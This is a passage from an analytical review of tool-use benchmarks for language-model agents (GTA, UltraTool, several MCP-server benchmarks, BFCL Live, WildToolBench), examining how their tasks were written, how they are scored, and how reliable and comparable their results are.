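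Real users don't follow such rules, and may ask for something no tool can do or leave out a detail that seems obvious to them. An annotator who must supply a solution with each query will rarely write such a request, even when trying hard to be realistic.

Queries sent by users also show how common each kind of request is. A quarter of GTA's tasks ask for an image, but that share depends on the examples the experts chose and the variations annotators thought of, so it isn't evidence that a quarter of users want an image.

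Human-written queries have one clear advantage over queries from a log. The writer knows what the query means and can record the answer, so nobody else has to work out afterwards what the user wanted.

Annotators can also base tasks on other people's needs. About 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, came from trained annotators who drew on Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own working days. Language models also proposed tasks, but these often had unrealistic input files or strung unrelated operations together. Public sources have limits too, because companies rarely publish their complete workflows, and the material available tends to be beginners' tutorials and isolated problems.

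### UltraTool: realistic requests without working tools

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planning, Creation, Usage* that a query should not depend on which tools already exist, so they start with the request and turn to the tools afterwards. Their benchmark, UltraTool, has 5,824 examples in 22 fields, including flights, hotels and alarms.

Experts from each field supplied complex queries and suggested tools that might help. The paper describes the experts both as writing the queries and as gathering "de-identified user queries", so it isn't entirely clear whether real users sent some of them. GPT-4 then produced more general and more complicated versions, and reviewers removed those that didn't match actual human needs. The final set mixes the queries the experts supplied with GPT-4's versions, so it is only partly "expert-written".

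GPT-4 also wrote a plan for each query before seeing any tools, invented the tools that were missing and filled in the arguments. Six experts corrected the results. The resulting 2,032 tools are only "skeletons", descriptions with a name, inputs and outputs but no program behind them. Huang and colleagues chose this design because existing tools can't meet many real demands. It lets them test whether a model notices that no suitable tool exists and can specify one, which GTA doesn't test.

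Because no tool runs, the model never has to respond to a result. For the request to put a run in the calendar if Saturday is dry, it could write a forecast call and a calendar call, but it would get no forecast to use in deciding whether to make the second. The scorer compares the arguments with the reference by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. A reference of 15:00 is one edit away from 13:00, which would put the run two hours early, but five edits away from "3 pm", which is correct.

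GPT-4 scored 76.0% overall on the Chinese version of UltraTool and 74.6% on the English one. The same version of GPT-4 had an answer accuracy of 46.6% on GTA. The UltraTool and GTA scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and UltraTool combines ratings by an LLM judge with several measures of agreement with reference solutions. GPT-4 drafted those solutions, which may also have given it an advantage. Still, the gap is a reminder that a model can plan well and make plausible calls without completing the task.

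### What a small test with fixed tools can measure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human-written tasks cost more than generated ones, and the cost limits their number. The paper gives no error bars, but with 172 scored tasks, a result near 47% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way (at 95% confidence). GPT-4 led GPT-4o in 2024 by the equivalent of about nine tasks, too few to establish which model was better. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the tasks are variations on 15 examples, and a model that can't handle one combination of tools may fail a whole group of tasks.

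Results for particular skills are even less certain. For example, only 15 of the 229 tasks need four tools. The queries and answers have also been public since July 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

GTA has only 14 tools, so it can't show how a model copes with hundreds, which benchmarks on live MCP servers try to test. Zhang and colleagues found that even 14 can distract a model. For each type of task, they kept only the tools whose output had most influenced a model's earlier answers. For tasks that involved reading text from an image and calculating with it, this left a text reader and a calculator or equation solver. Six of seven small open models did better with the shorter lists. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40.2% to 45.5%, and Qwen3-8B from 10.7% to 22.3%. On a synthetic benchmark, they also increased the number of tools from 30 to 240. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 34.5%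 when it received all of them but stayed at 53.8% or above with the shortened lists.

The tools also keep no record of what earlier calls have changed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) criticises GTA for covering "only 14 tools in a stateless setting". GTA has no tasks in which an agent can leave the user with a mistake to fix, such as a wrong hotel booking or a deleted calendar entry.

Finally, a fixed list can become outdated even if every tool still works. Six of GTA's tools extract information from images, which many current models can do without help. In the original set-up, Qwen3.5-9B scored only 6.3% without tools, so it apparently relied on them to learn what the images contained. If an agent passes the photo of the eggs straight to a model with vision, the model may count them itself, and its correct answer would then be evidence of vision and arithmetic rather than tool use.

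## Benchmarks on live MCP servers

GTA largely avoids outages because each laboratory installs the benchmark's 14 tools on its own machine. Since 2025, several teams have tried to test models on hundreds of working tools, using servers that developers publish for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). As with RapidAPI, the marketplace behind ToolBench, a listing in a catalogue of MCP servers doesn't guarantee that the service works.

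### How many public servers run

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of server availability. The researchers tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, every week for three months. The share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in week 12. The paper's introduction gives 20.7% as the share of unavailable servers, but that is the fall in percentage points. The correct share at the end was 48%.

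Developers also publish many servers as packages that anyone can download and run. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason why MCP tools are more stable than ToolBench's APIs in *LiveMCPBench*. A downloaded copy remains available if its developer closes the service, but it may not start. Liu and colleagues downloaded 1,461 packages and had 515 (35%) left after discarding those they couldn't deploy. A local copy may also fetch its data from an online service, which can change or close.

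### Five benchmarks

Three other benchmarks use public servers in different ways. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 hand-picked servers and tasks written by experts. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes only the tool definitions and replaces the tools themselves with newly written programs. The similarly named *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) is a different benchmark. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates a benchmark from any set of servers and was tried on 121 servers.

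| Benchmark | Servers | What runs during the test | Source of the tasks | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench, August 2025 | 70, from 5,588 listings; none needs a key | Local copies with live online data | Students, who could use LLMs for ideas (95 tasks) | LLM judge checks the run against key points | Claude Sonnet 4: 79.0%; most of the 12 models: 30–50% |
| MCPAgentBench, December 2025 | 141, rebuilt from a pool of 9,714 definitions | Mock programs | Existing datasets, edited by hand (178 tasks) | Calls must match one fixed solution | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 71.6 out of 100 |
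| MCP-Atlas, results from May 2026 | 36, chosen by hand; some need accounts | Real servers with live data | Experts (1,000 tasks) | LLM judge checks the final answer against a list of facts | Muse Spark: 82.2%; Claude Opus 4.7: 79.1% |
| MCPEvol-Bench, July 2026 | 123; none needs a key | Local copies, original and modified | DeepSeek-Chat (201 tasks) | LLM judge gives 1 to 10 points | GPT-5.4: 7.2 with original tools, 6.2 with modified ones |
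| DynamicMCPBench, July 2026 | 121 | Recorded responses | LLMs (750 tasks) | A program checks for required effects in all three attempts | Qwen3.7-Max: 51.2% |

Three of the five benchmarks run real servers during the test. For MCPAgentBench, an LLM wrote a Python function to imitate each tool, and experts corrected it. Like StableToolBench, MCPAgentBench gives up real responses to make results easier to reproduce.

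The results in the last column aren't comparable. DynamicMCPBench counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed. Qwen3.7-Max scores 58.9% when each attempt is counted separately. MCPAgentBench has a second score that also requires calls to be made in the expected order or in parallel. On everyday tasks with two independent calls, GPT-5 scored 73.8 under the main rule and 0 under the stricter one. A user might wait slightly longer if the calls are made one at a time, but would still get the result.

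Scoring errors also matter when models have similar scores. In MCP-Atlas, for example, the top two models are 3.1 points apart, and using a different LLM as judge changes a model's score by about as much.

### Working tools, invented requests

Using real servers does not make the queries realistic. For MCPEvol-Bench, Liu and colleagues took two to five random servers from one category and had DeepSeek-Chat write a request that needed several of their tools. ChatGPT wrote ToolBench's queries in a similar way. The pipeline then rated each request out of 10 for solvability and for "practical utility", meaning that it met a genuine need rather than a contrived one. To be kept, a request needed at least 9 for solvability but only 6 for utility. Models then attempted the remaining requests, and an LLM judge and human reviewers assessed the runs.

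These checks probably remove the strangest requests. But, as with Firefly's realism ratings, nobody compared the requests with a record of real users' requests.

Students proposed 300 tasks for LiveMCPBench, drawing on their own experience, and Mo and colleagues kept 95. However, every task had to depend on current information and need more than one tool, which rules out many ordinary requests. One task is to summarise trends on WeChat Reading, a book app, in a PDF with a word cloud, saved under a given name in /root/pdf. Someone might want this report, but few people would ask for it to be saved in a system folder.

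MCP-Atlas took the most human effort, an average of 4.6 hours of expert work per task. Its queries never name a tool, and 98.6% of them need at least two servers. In one example, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, then for the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate". The two requests share little except the word "locality", so even experts can join unrelated requests when they have to combine servers.

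In the same example, the judge looks for five facts and scores each 1, 0.5 or 0. To pass, an answer must average at least 0.75. Two facts concern the paper, and the other three are the three-way tie for first place among the campaigns, their dates and their localities. Suppose a model gets both facts about the paper right but reports only one of the campaigns, and the judge gives half credit for each of the last three facts. The answer fails with a score of (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.70. A careful assistant would mention the tie, but the user asked about a single campaign and might be satisfied with the answer.

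MCPAgentBench started with what its developers call real-world user queries from public datasets. They then edited tasks and tools by hand until each task had exactly one solution. This editing may have removed the vagueness that made user-written queries realistic.

### What disappears with the login

Mo and colleagues report that most MCP servers need a key or a connection to an outside service. They dropped these servers so that other laboratories could install the whole collection without applying for dozens of keys. After this step and a quality check, 70 of 5,588 listings (1.3%) remained.

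Like Firefly's exclusion of servers with logins, this filter removes tools tied to an account, such as email, calendars, workplace chat and customer records. Some tasks use a plain file instead. In one MCPEvol-Bench task, a user planning a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai wants the morning trains added to a travel list in a text file called work.md.

The benchmark also leaves out commercial services that need a key, even if they hold no personal data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that companies often maintain such servers and update them more frequently, and they hope to add Google Maps and Hugging Face. They say that leaving these services out doesn't affect their conclusions. This is plausible for their main finding, that models do worse when tools change, but less convincing for a company that wants to know how well a model will manage its customers' appointments.

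What remains can be a strange mixture. When Kamiński and colleagues reran a sample of calls from their 121 servers, 46% of the completed calls went to law and compliance tools. Many of these tools came from one publisher with a separate server for each country's laws. The 46% share reflects what developers have published, not how often users have legal questions.

MCP-Atlas includes services that require logins, such as Notion, Slack and Google Workspace, but at most 163 of its 1,000 tasks need one of these three. The published version leaves out the credentials. Because the judge reads only the final answer, it can't check whether the model sent an email or moved an appointment.

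### MCP-Persona: simulating personal apps

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, replace the missing apps with simulations. They set up test accounts with 12 services, including Slack, Instagram, email and the workplace platform Lark. They recorded real calls to these services, many of them deliberately faulty, and had an LLM write a program for each tool that reproduced its responses and error messages. They then filled the simulated accounts with users, chats and calendars. Unlike StableToolBench's original simulator, the programs save every change, so an event that the model creates is still there the next time it reads the calendar.

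To test the method, the team compared the simulated Lark tools with 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. The simulation matched the real success or failure on 47 of them, while a version written from the documentation alone matched 29. This is good evidence that recording real behaviour makes a simulation more accurate, but the test covered only Lark, and the simulations of the other 11 services may be more or less accurate.

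An LLM drafted the 173 tasks from sequences of tools and removed details that people tend to leave out. Human annotators then checked and revised the tasks. In one task, a user wants to send "my supervisor, Song Ke" a polite message requesting leave. The agent has to find out that Song Ke uses Lark. One agent instead made up a recipient on another platform, WeCom, sent the message there and stopped. A user could miss work without permission because of this kind of mistake, and a benchmark of public look-up tools would not reveal it.

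The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met an average of 38.7% of a task's checkpoints and scored above 80% on only one task in ten. GPT-5 averaged 37.0%. Both models date from 2025. The annotators deliberately made tasks harder, for example by changing a request to summarise one post into a request to summarise ten, so the scores don't show how often a model would fail on people's typical requests.

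### Finding one tool among hundreds

In LiveMCPBench, the model describes what it needs, and a search component returns the five closest matches from 527 tools. Reviewers of failed runs by two Claude models attributed half the errors to this search. For instance, it missed a YouTube tool that could convert videos to MP3 because the tool's description mentioned extracting audio tracks.

Kamiński and colleagues measured the effect more directly. Their main test gives the model every tool it needs plus some distractors. On 150 tasks, they instead gave four models only the eight tools that a search component ranked highest. Pass rates fell from 37–54% to 21–31%. The search found all the necessary tools for only 48% of the tasks. Across the search settings, only one of the 1,905 attempts that lacked a necessary tool passed.

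One of the models, MiniMax-M3, also received all 1,168 tools at once. It scored 36%, compared with 44% when it received the main test's selection of tools and 24% when it had to use the search. The extra tools lowered its score, but failing to find the right tool lowered it more. A score from a benchmark that includes search therefore measures the search as well as the model. A company that connects ten tools directly to its assistant can learn more from a test without search.

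### When the data change

Like GTA's annotators, the experts who wrote MCP-Atlas's tasks had to make sure the answers would stay correct even if live data changed during the evaluation. Bandi and colleagues also fixed the version of each server, but they warn that some tasks may still become unsolvable or trivial as services change. In LiveMCPBench, where tasks are meant to depend on current information, the judge checks whether the model completed the necessary steps and took its information from the tools.

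To measure how fast responses change, Kamiński and colleagues repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs. Of the 938 calls that completed, 67% returned a different result than before. Only 0.4% of all calls broke for an identifiable reason, such as a changed input format, but another 320 failed for unclear reasons. If all those failures were permanent, about 26% of the calls would count as broken.

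Responses stayed the same for 90% of calls to developer tools but only 19% of calls to science and health tools. A different response doesn't always mean a different answer, since a search might return the same pages in a new order. So at most 67% of the completed calls had a change that mattered.

Because of this drift, DynamicMCPBench explores the live servers to create its tasks but tests models on recorded responses. As with Firefly's replayed responses, a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, so a model that finds a new way to solve the task fails.

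### When the tools change

Developers also change the tools themselves. Liu and colleagues studied the histories of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, 32.5% of the original tools had been modified and 22.1% were missing.

To test how server changes affect models, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the servers' code over five rounds. It chose from 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewriting a description. It had to preserve the original functions, and DeepSeek-Chat wrote test cases to check the edits. Liu and colleagues then gave models the same tasks with the original and the modified servers. To check the simulated changes against real ones, they also compared the current versions of 50 servers with older versions, using 86 tasks.

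| Model | Original servers | After five rounds of changes | Current versions (86 tasks) | Older versions (86 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

The three models score nearly the same on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6 scores clearly higher than the other two after the changes. A benchmark with only one version of each tool would not have shown this difference.

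The train journey to Shanghai shows how a small edit to a tool description can cause a failure. With the original description, the model gave the ticket tool the names of the two cities and received all the trains between them. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The model looked up the codes and then searched between just two stations, so it missed the trains from the others. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although the old method would presumably still have worked.

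Liu and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a failure to adapt. But each attempt began without any memory of the earlier tools, so those tools could not have influenced the model's behavior. Another explanation is that the tasks were fitted to the original tools. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks for those tools, and the pipeline kept only the tasks that suited them, so almost any change to the tools could make the match worse. Scores also fell on older versions of the servers, which is consistent with this explanation. Servers tend to gain tools and parameters over time, so the older versions should have been easier if added complexity were the whole problem.

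### Scoring by effects

Kamiński and colleagues use an ordinary program to check each run against a list of effects that any solution must produce, rather than comparing answers with a stored text. To create the list, an LLM first pursues a goal on the live servers. If it succeeds, a second LLM derives the list from the record. Each effect is either a call to a suitable tool with certain arguments or the appearance of certain text in a tool's response or the final message. The list can also include forbidden actions, such as deleting a file, and rules about order.

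In one task, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The query lists the latest ticker information, quarterly earnings and one year of prices. To pass, a model has to fetch all three kinds of data. It can get the prices with either of two tools, and it can still pass if the prices have changed since the recording.

The example also shows weaknesses in the method. The model must retrieve annual balance sheets and income statements, which the user didn't list. A model that supplies exactly what is on the list will fail, although "financial health" arguably implies the other documents. The final message must also contain certain words, including "fundamentals" and "balance sheet". Kamiński and colleagues state that they never grade the final answer, but this check comes close to doing so. Only 15.5% of the required calls allow more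 than one tool.

Of the 750 tasks, 31% were solved by none of the 24 models and 2% by all of them. The average pass rate was 39% for tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes, and they may do the same for the scorer. If the scorer wrongly rejected 10% of correct effects, independently of one another, a flawless model would pass 81% of tasks with two required effects (0.9²) but only 53% of tasks with six (0.9⁶). The decline from 39% to 13% probably reflects both kinds of error, but the pass rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

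### Hard or broken?

Stronger current models might solve some of the 31% of tasks that no tested model solved. The team ran 16 of the 24 models on its own hardware, and most of those were small. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which are among those companies' smaller models.

Other tasks are defective. When Kamiński and colleagues scored the recorded solutions against their own lists of effects, 104 of the 750 failed. These tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to defeat every model. If u is the share of the other 646 tasks that no model solved, then

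646u + 104 × 4.3u ≈ 0.31 × 750,

which gives u ≈ 0.21. Assuming both figures use the same definition of "unsolved", about 95 of the roughly 230 unsolved tasks fail their own check. That leaves about 137 that pass it.

According to the paper, removing the 104 tasks raises every model's score by about six points without changing the ranking. The weakest models can't have gained that much. The lowest-scoring model passed 54 tasks, or 7.2%, so its score on the remaining 646 would be at most 8.4%.

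Some of the other 137 may also be faulty, because a recorded solution can pass its own check even if the list requires too much. Human reviewers gave 975 verdicts on runs of the best model that the team hosted itself. They passed 230 of the 461 runs that the program had failed, but rejected only 26 of the 514 that it had passed. The model's success rate was 74% by their verdicts, compared with 53% by the program's. The paper therefore treats its scores as lower bounds.

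Some tasks also refer to files or database tables that no longer exist when the test is run, and a model that asks a sensible question can fail. To separate the hard tasks from the broken ones, people would have to try the unsolved tasks with the live tools, as MCP-Atlas's experts did for every task they wrote.

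## BFCL Live and WildToolBench: starting from what users sent

Tasks that run on live MCP servers use real tools, but experts, students or language models wrote most of the requests. Two other benchmarks started from messages that people had sent. The "Live" part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) consists of queries and functions that companies and developers contributed. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, by a team from Tencent and King's College London, introduced WildToolBench, which models new dialogues on logs of user conversations.

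### Who contributed the Live queries

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that a standard test of tool calls is hard to build because validity is hard to judge automatically and a wide range of real-world functions is hard to obtain. To get the functions, they combined expert-curated material with functions and prompts contributed by users. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, added the Live data in August 2024 with the second version. According to Gorilla's guide to running the test, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, this data came from enterprises and open-source contributors.

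The Live tasks span the same categories as the older curated ones, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains. *ToolACE-DEV* (2025) defines four of them. In a single-function task, the model receives one function and should call it once. In a "multiple" task, it receives two to four functions and should pick the right one. A "parallel" task needs several calls for one query, such as forecasts for both Pittsburgh and Boston, and a "parallel multiple" task requires both choosing among functions and making several calls. Other tasks, called irrelevance detection in BFCL, offer only functions that don't fit the query, so the model should make no call.

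The contributed material is messier than the curated set. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes it as diverse and noisy, with ambiguous queries and complex APIs that have nested parameters. For example, a calendar function might take an event that contains a list of guests, each with a name and an email address.

The "users" in "user-contributed" are mostly developers and companies that connect models to their own software, because contributing an item requires a function definition, and a person who wants a run in their calendar never sees one. Some of their queries may be messages from customers, and others may be inputs that a developer typed to try out a product. Live is better evidence about the requests that reach such software than queries invented by ChatGPT, but the contributors aren't a random sample of companies, let alone of customers.

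Many of the queries also seem to concern the same functions. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) used 1,935 Live rows to train and test a system for choosing tools. It grouped all queries that shared a function name so that no function would appear in both the training and the test data, which led to what the paper calls a "severe reduction". A company that sent a hundred queries about one product would produce such a cluster, and its product would count a hundred times as much in the score as that of a company that sent one.

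### "Live" functions that don't run

"Live" refers to the source of the data. BFCL doesn't send the model's calls for these tasks to a working service. Patil and colleagues explain that checking the structure of a call instead of running every tool lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. The checker turns the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the function name from each argument, and compares it with a reference. It therefore ignores differences in spacing but rejects a wrong date. Auditors have since found errors in this matching.

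Oddly, some of the curated tasks come closer to real execution than the contributed ones. *HyFunc* (2026) notes that one part of the curated set is scored by matching calls and another by the response a call produces. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a package that runs the benchmark, calls the group of contributed tasks AST_LIVE.

Matching avoids the outages that spoiled ToolBench, and it lets companies contribute functions without giving outsiders access to their systems. But, as in UltraTool, the model never receives a response to its call, so these tasks don't test what it would do next.

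A fixed set of queries can also contain accidental clues. Of the 1,935 rows mentioned above, from the "multiple" and irrelevance categories, 508 (26%) offered only one function, and in all of them the right response was to make no call. A system could get these rows right without reading the query, by never calling a function that is offered alone. This is a problem for researchers who train or test on just these two categories, but the clue disappears if they include the single-function tasks, which do require a call.

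The same change to a model can affect its curated and Live scores very differently. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that one round of extra training lowered a small model's accuracy by 57 points on the curated tasks but only 18 on the Live ones. With cleaner training data, the model's accuracy on Live tasks matched its original 76.5%, but its irrelevance detection fell from 81.1% to 74.4% on Live queries and from 88.8% to 75.0% on curated ones. A company whose customers often ask for things its tools can't do would consider this version worse than the original, even though it made Live calls just as accurately.

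An overall score hides these differences. It is even harder to interpret when a run is incomplete, because BFCL's software scores every skipped category as zero. Gorilla also provides separate result files for the Live, curated and multi-turn tasks, which are more informative for choosing a model.

### From logs to 256 dialogues

BFCL's single-turn tasks, including the Live ones, end after one request. To test whole conversations, the WildToolBench team analysed a large collection of real user logs and described what it saw as three patterns of behaviour. It then sampled the logs uniformly and used the samples as prompt examples, so that language models would write similar scenarios without exposing the original users.

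The team took its tools from the collection that ToolAlpaca had used, 400 lists with about 1,600 public APIs, and gave each scenario a suitable subset. Five experts corrected unreasonable combinations of tools and faulty parameters, which left 256 scenarios.

A language model playing the user wrote the first draft of each message. The published prompts contain rules much like those behind ToolBench's queries. The model had to write five tasks at a time, which had to require the supplied tools without naming them. It had to vary the tone and sentence type and make each task longer than the last. Each task had to state every required input unless it was meant to lack information. So the model still wrote the drafts to fit the tools, although the scenario had come from a log-based prompt.

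The experts then chose and rewrote the best of several candidates. Their main complaint was that the dialogues were too well organised. In one draft, the user asks "What is the weather like in Beijing today?" and, after the answer, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?", so the model has to infer both the subject and the date from the earlier turn.

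Another model played the assistant and made the tool calls. After automatic checks for invented functions and arguments, five experts corrected the calls, and the corrected versions became the ground truth. Reviewers then repeatedly examined random samples of 20% of the data, and the share they considered sound rose from 62% to 100%. Nine experts spent a month on the whole process. However, reviewers can miss the same fault twice, and even if they missed nothing, a clean sample of 51 dialogues (20% of 256) would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% in the rest.

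### Three habits of users

The team calls the first pattern "compositional tasks". People often put several simple requests into one message, such as asking about the weather in several cities and for help planning a trip. Each part is easy, but the model has to work out which calls depend on each other and which it can make at the same time.

The second pattern is hidden intent. A message may omit a detail given earlier, as in the question about Shanghai. It may refer to something indirectly, such as "the second point", or depend on a message from several turns ago. References to distant turns were the hardest, and no model exceeded 50% on them.

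In the third pattern, "instruction transition", users switch between kinds of message. The benchmark has four kinds of task: those that need one tool call, those that need several, those where the model should ask for a missing detail, and chat or questions that need no tool. Each of the 256 dialogues has four tasks, 1,024 in total, so the kind of task can change up to three times per dialogue.

Accuracy fell as the number of changes rose, by up to 30% in some cases. The team suggests that dialogues with frequent changes may contain harder requests, and that a model may be influenced by its own earlier behaviour, so that after calling a tool it tends to call one again. The comparison can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to place the same request after different conversations and see whether the model's response changes.

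Most of the benchmarks discussed so far lack clarification tasks. In a quarter of WildToolBench's tasks, the correct response is to ask a clarifying question, which GTA counted as a failure. Most models did badly on these tasks because they called a function when they should have asked. GPT-4o was right on 39.5% of them and GPT-5 on 31.6%.

### Matching calls to every valid order

WildToolBench, like BFCL Live, doesn't depend on live services during the test. According to the project's website, each dialogue comes with the expected calls and stored tool responses. A call that doesn't match any expected one ends the attempt, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model would correct its call after an error message.

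The scorer can accept more than one order of calls. Experts marked which calls depend on earlier ones, and a program listed every order that respects those dependencies, including orders with simultaneous calls. In one example, call A is a search, B investigates what A found, and C makes a slide and doesn't depend on either. The scorer accepts three orders in which the model makes one call at a time (A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B). It also accepts A and C together followed by B, and A followed by B and C together.

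A separate measure, the optimal path rate, is how often a model takes one of the shortest routes, which here are the two with simultaneous calls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the tasks with several calls but had an optimal path rate of 0%, apparently because it made its calls one after another. Its users would have waited longer for the same result. WildToolBench reports speed and correctness separately, so a slow success doesn't count as a failure.

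The results for each type of dependency are based on uneven numbers of tasks. For tasks in which each call depends on the previous one, all the accuracies are multiples of 6.25%, which implies only 16 such tasks. By the same reasoning, 84 tasks mix dependent and independent calls. So only about 100 of the 1,024 tasks test whether a model can use one tool's response to make the next call within a single request.

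### Four successes in a row

The best of the 57 models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 14.5% of the dialogues without an error. The table shows accuracy on each kind of task for this model and five others.

| Model | One call | Several calls | Clarification | Chat | All tasks | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 94.9% | 61.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 56.5% | 12.5% |
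| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 41.8% | 39.5% | 78.1% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.5% | 36.7% | 28.9% | 64.8% | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 25.9% | 0.0% |

The team's headline is that no model gets more than 15% of dialogues fully right. A reader could take this to mean that models fail at nearly everything users ask, but Gemini completed 61% of the individual tasks. Its accuracy was 78.1% on the first task of a dialogue, 63.7% on the second, 52.0% on the third and 50.4% on the fourth. If success on one task were independent of success on the others, the share of perfect dialogues would be

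0.781 × 0.637 × 0.520 × 0.504 ≈ 0.130,

or 13.0%, close to the actual 14.5%. Much of the low headline score therefore comes from requiring four successes in a row. At an average accuracy of 61%, a model would score 61% if each dialogue had one task and about 2% if it had eight.

Whether four successes in a row is the right standard depends on the conversation. Someone planning a trip may need every booking to be right, while someone who asks about the weather in four cities can still use three correct answers if the fourth is wrong. In real use, people can also correct the assistant, but the benchmark's user messages are written in advance.

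The decline from the first task to the fourth is more informative than the headline result. The team attributes it to later tasks relying more on earlier turns. Having more of the easy chat tasks at the start could also cause a decline, but the scores of Hammer2.1-1.5B, a very small model, suggest this isn't the reason. Hammer got nearly all the chat tasks right and almost nothing else, so its accuracy at each position roughly equals the share of chat tasks there. Its accuracy was 26%, 26%, 27% and 25% at the four positions, so the chat tasks are spread evenly. The scores don't show whether the other three kinds of task are too.

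Hammer scored 96.1% on chat tasks, higher than every large model in the table, but was right on only 4.7% of tasks that needed one call. The scorer checks tool calls, and the right number of calls for a chat task is zero, so a model that hardly ever calls a tool will do well whether or not its replies are useful.

Extra calls can also harm users. The team classified 31.7% of GPT-5's errors as redundant calls, the largest group for that model. The accuracy score counts a repeated forecast check as a failure, just like a repeated hotel booking, although only the booking harms the user.

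The benchmark has only 256 dialogues, too few to rank the top five models, which are within seven dialogues of each other. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 37 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36, each with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points (at 95% confidence). The sample is large enough to distinguish the top five from GPT-5, which completed 15.

All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the project's website still gives results for the same 57 models, so the 15% ceiling is weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison with other benchmarks is more useful today. The team collected scores for ten models on BFCL's second version, which introduced the Live data. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the ten on WildToolBench and ninth on BFCL. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order.

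Part of this disagreement is noise, since several models score very close together on WildToolBench and the BFCL scores came from different sources. But the benchmarks also test different skills. BFCL's second version has only single-turn tasks, so models never need information from an earlier message. A company choosing a model for long conversations would have learned little from the rankings on that version.

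### A different mix, a different winner

WildToolBench gives each of its four kinds of task the same weight. Suppose instead that 85% of a company's requests need one tool call, and that 5% need several calls, 5% need clarification and 5% are chat. This mix is hypothetical, but it is plausible for an assistant that mostly looks up orders or opening hours. The expected accuracy of xLAM-2-70B, an open model trained specifically for tool use, would be

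0.85 × 64.5 + 0.05 × (36.7 + 28.9 + 64.8) ≈ 61.3%.

For Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the same calculation gives

0.85 × 56.6 + 0.05 × (40.2 + 52.3 + 94.9) ≈ 57.5%.

Gemini leads by 12.3 points with equal weights, but xLAM leads by 3.8 with the new mix. If the other three kinds of task stay equally common, xLAM leads when single-call tasks make up more than about 71% of requests.

This calculation is rough. Each accuracy comes from 256 tasks and has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, so xLAM's advantage on single calls could be partly luck. The calculation also assumes that a company's single-call requests are about as hard as the benchmark's. But it shows that a ranking can depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark's builders chose to include. Including equal numbers is a sensible way to measure each skill with similar precision, but it makes the overall score a poor predictor of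 overall success unless users also send equal numbers of each kind.

This makes it hard to fully accept the team's claim that, because it sampled uniformly from the logs, its scenarios "follow the same distribution as the real logs". The claim may be roughly true of topics, such as weather, travel or documents, though a model shown a few examples doesn't necessarily reproduce the proportions of the collection they came from. It can hardly be true of the kinds of task, because the team set those proportions itself. The team also controlled how often the kind of task changes, and picked tools partly to cover every type of parameter.

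The patterns are probably also more common in the benchmark than in the logs. The paper cites earlier research in which 80% of users asked follow-up questions and might change or leave out details. Its own comparison of benchmarks lists WildToolBench at 100% for both hidden information and instruction transitions. The team doesn't report how many conversations it analysed, what product they came from or how often each pattern occurred. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models struggle with these patterns, but weak evidence of how often users would run into the problem.

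The number of tasks in each BFCL Live category doesn't measure traffic either, because it depends on what people contributed and what the team kept. Anyone who knows their own mix of tasks can at least recalculate the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* publicly records which models answered each of 4,133 items correctly, and the WildToolBench team provides the full runs of all 57 models.

### Why the logs stay closed

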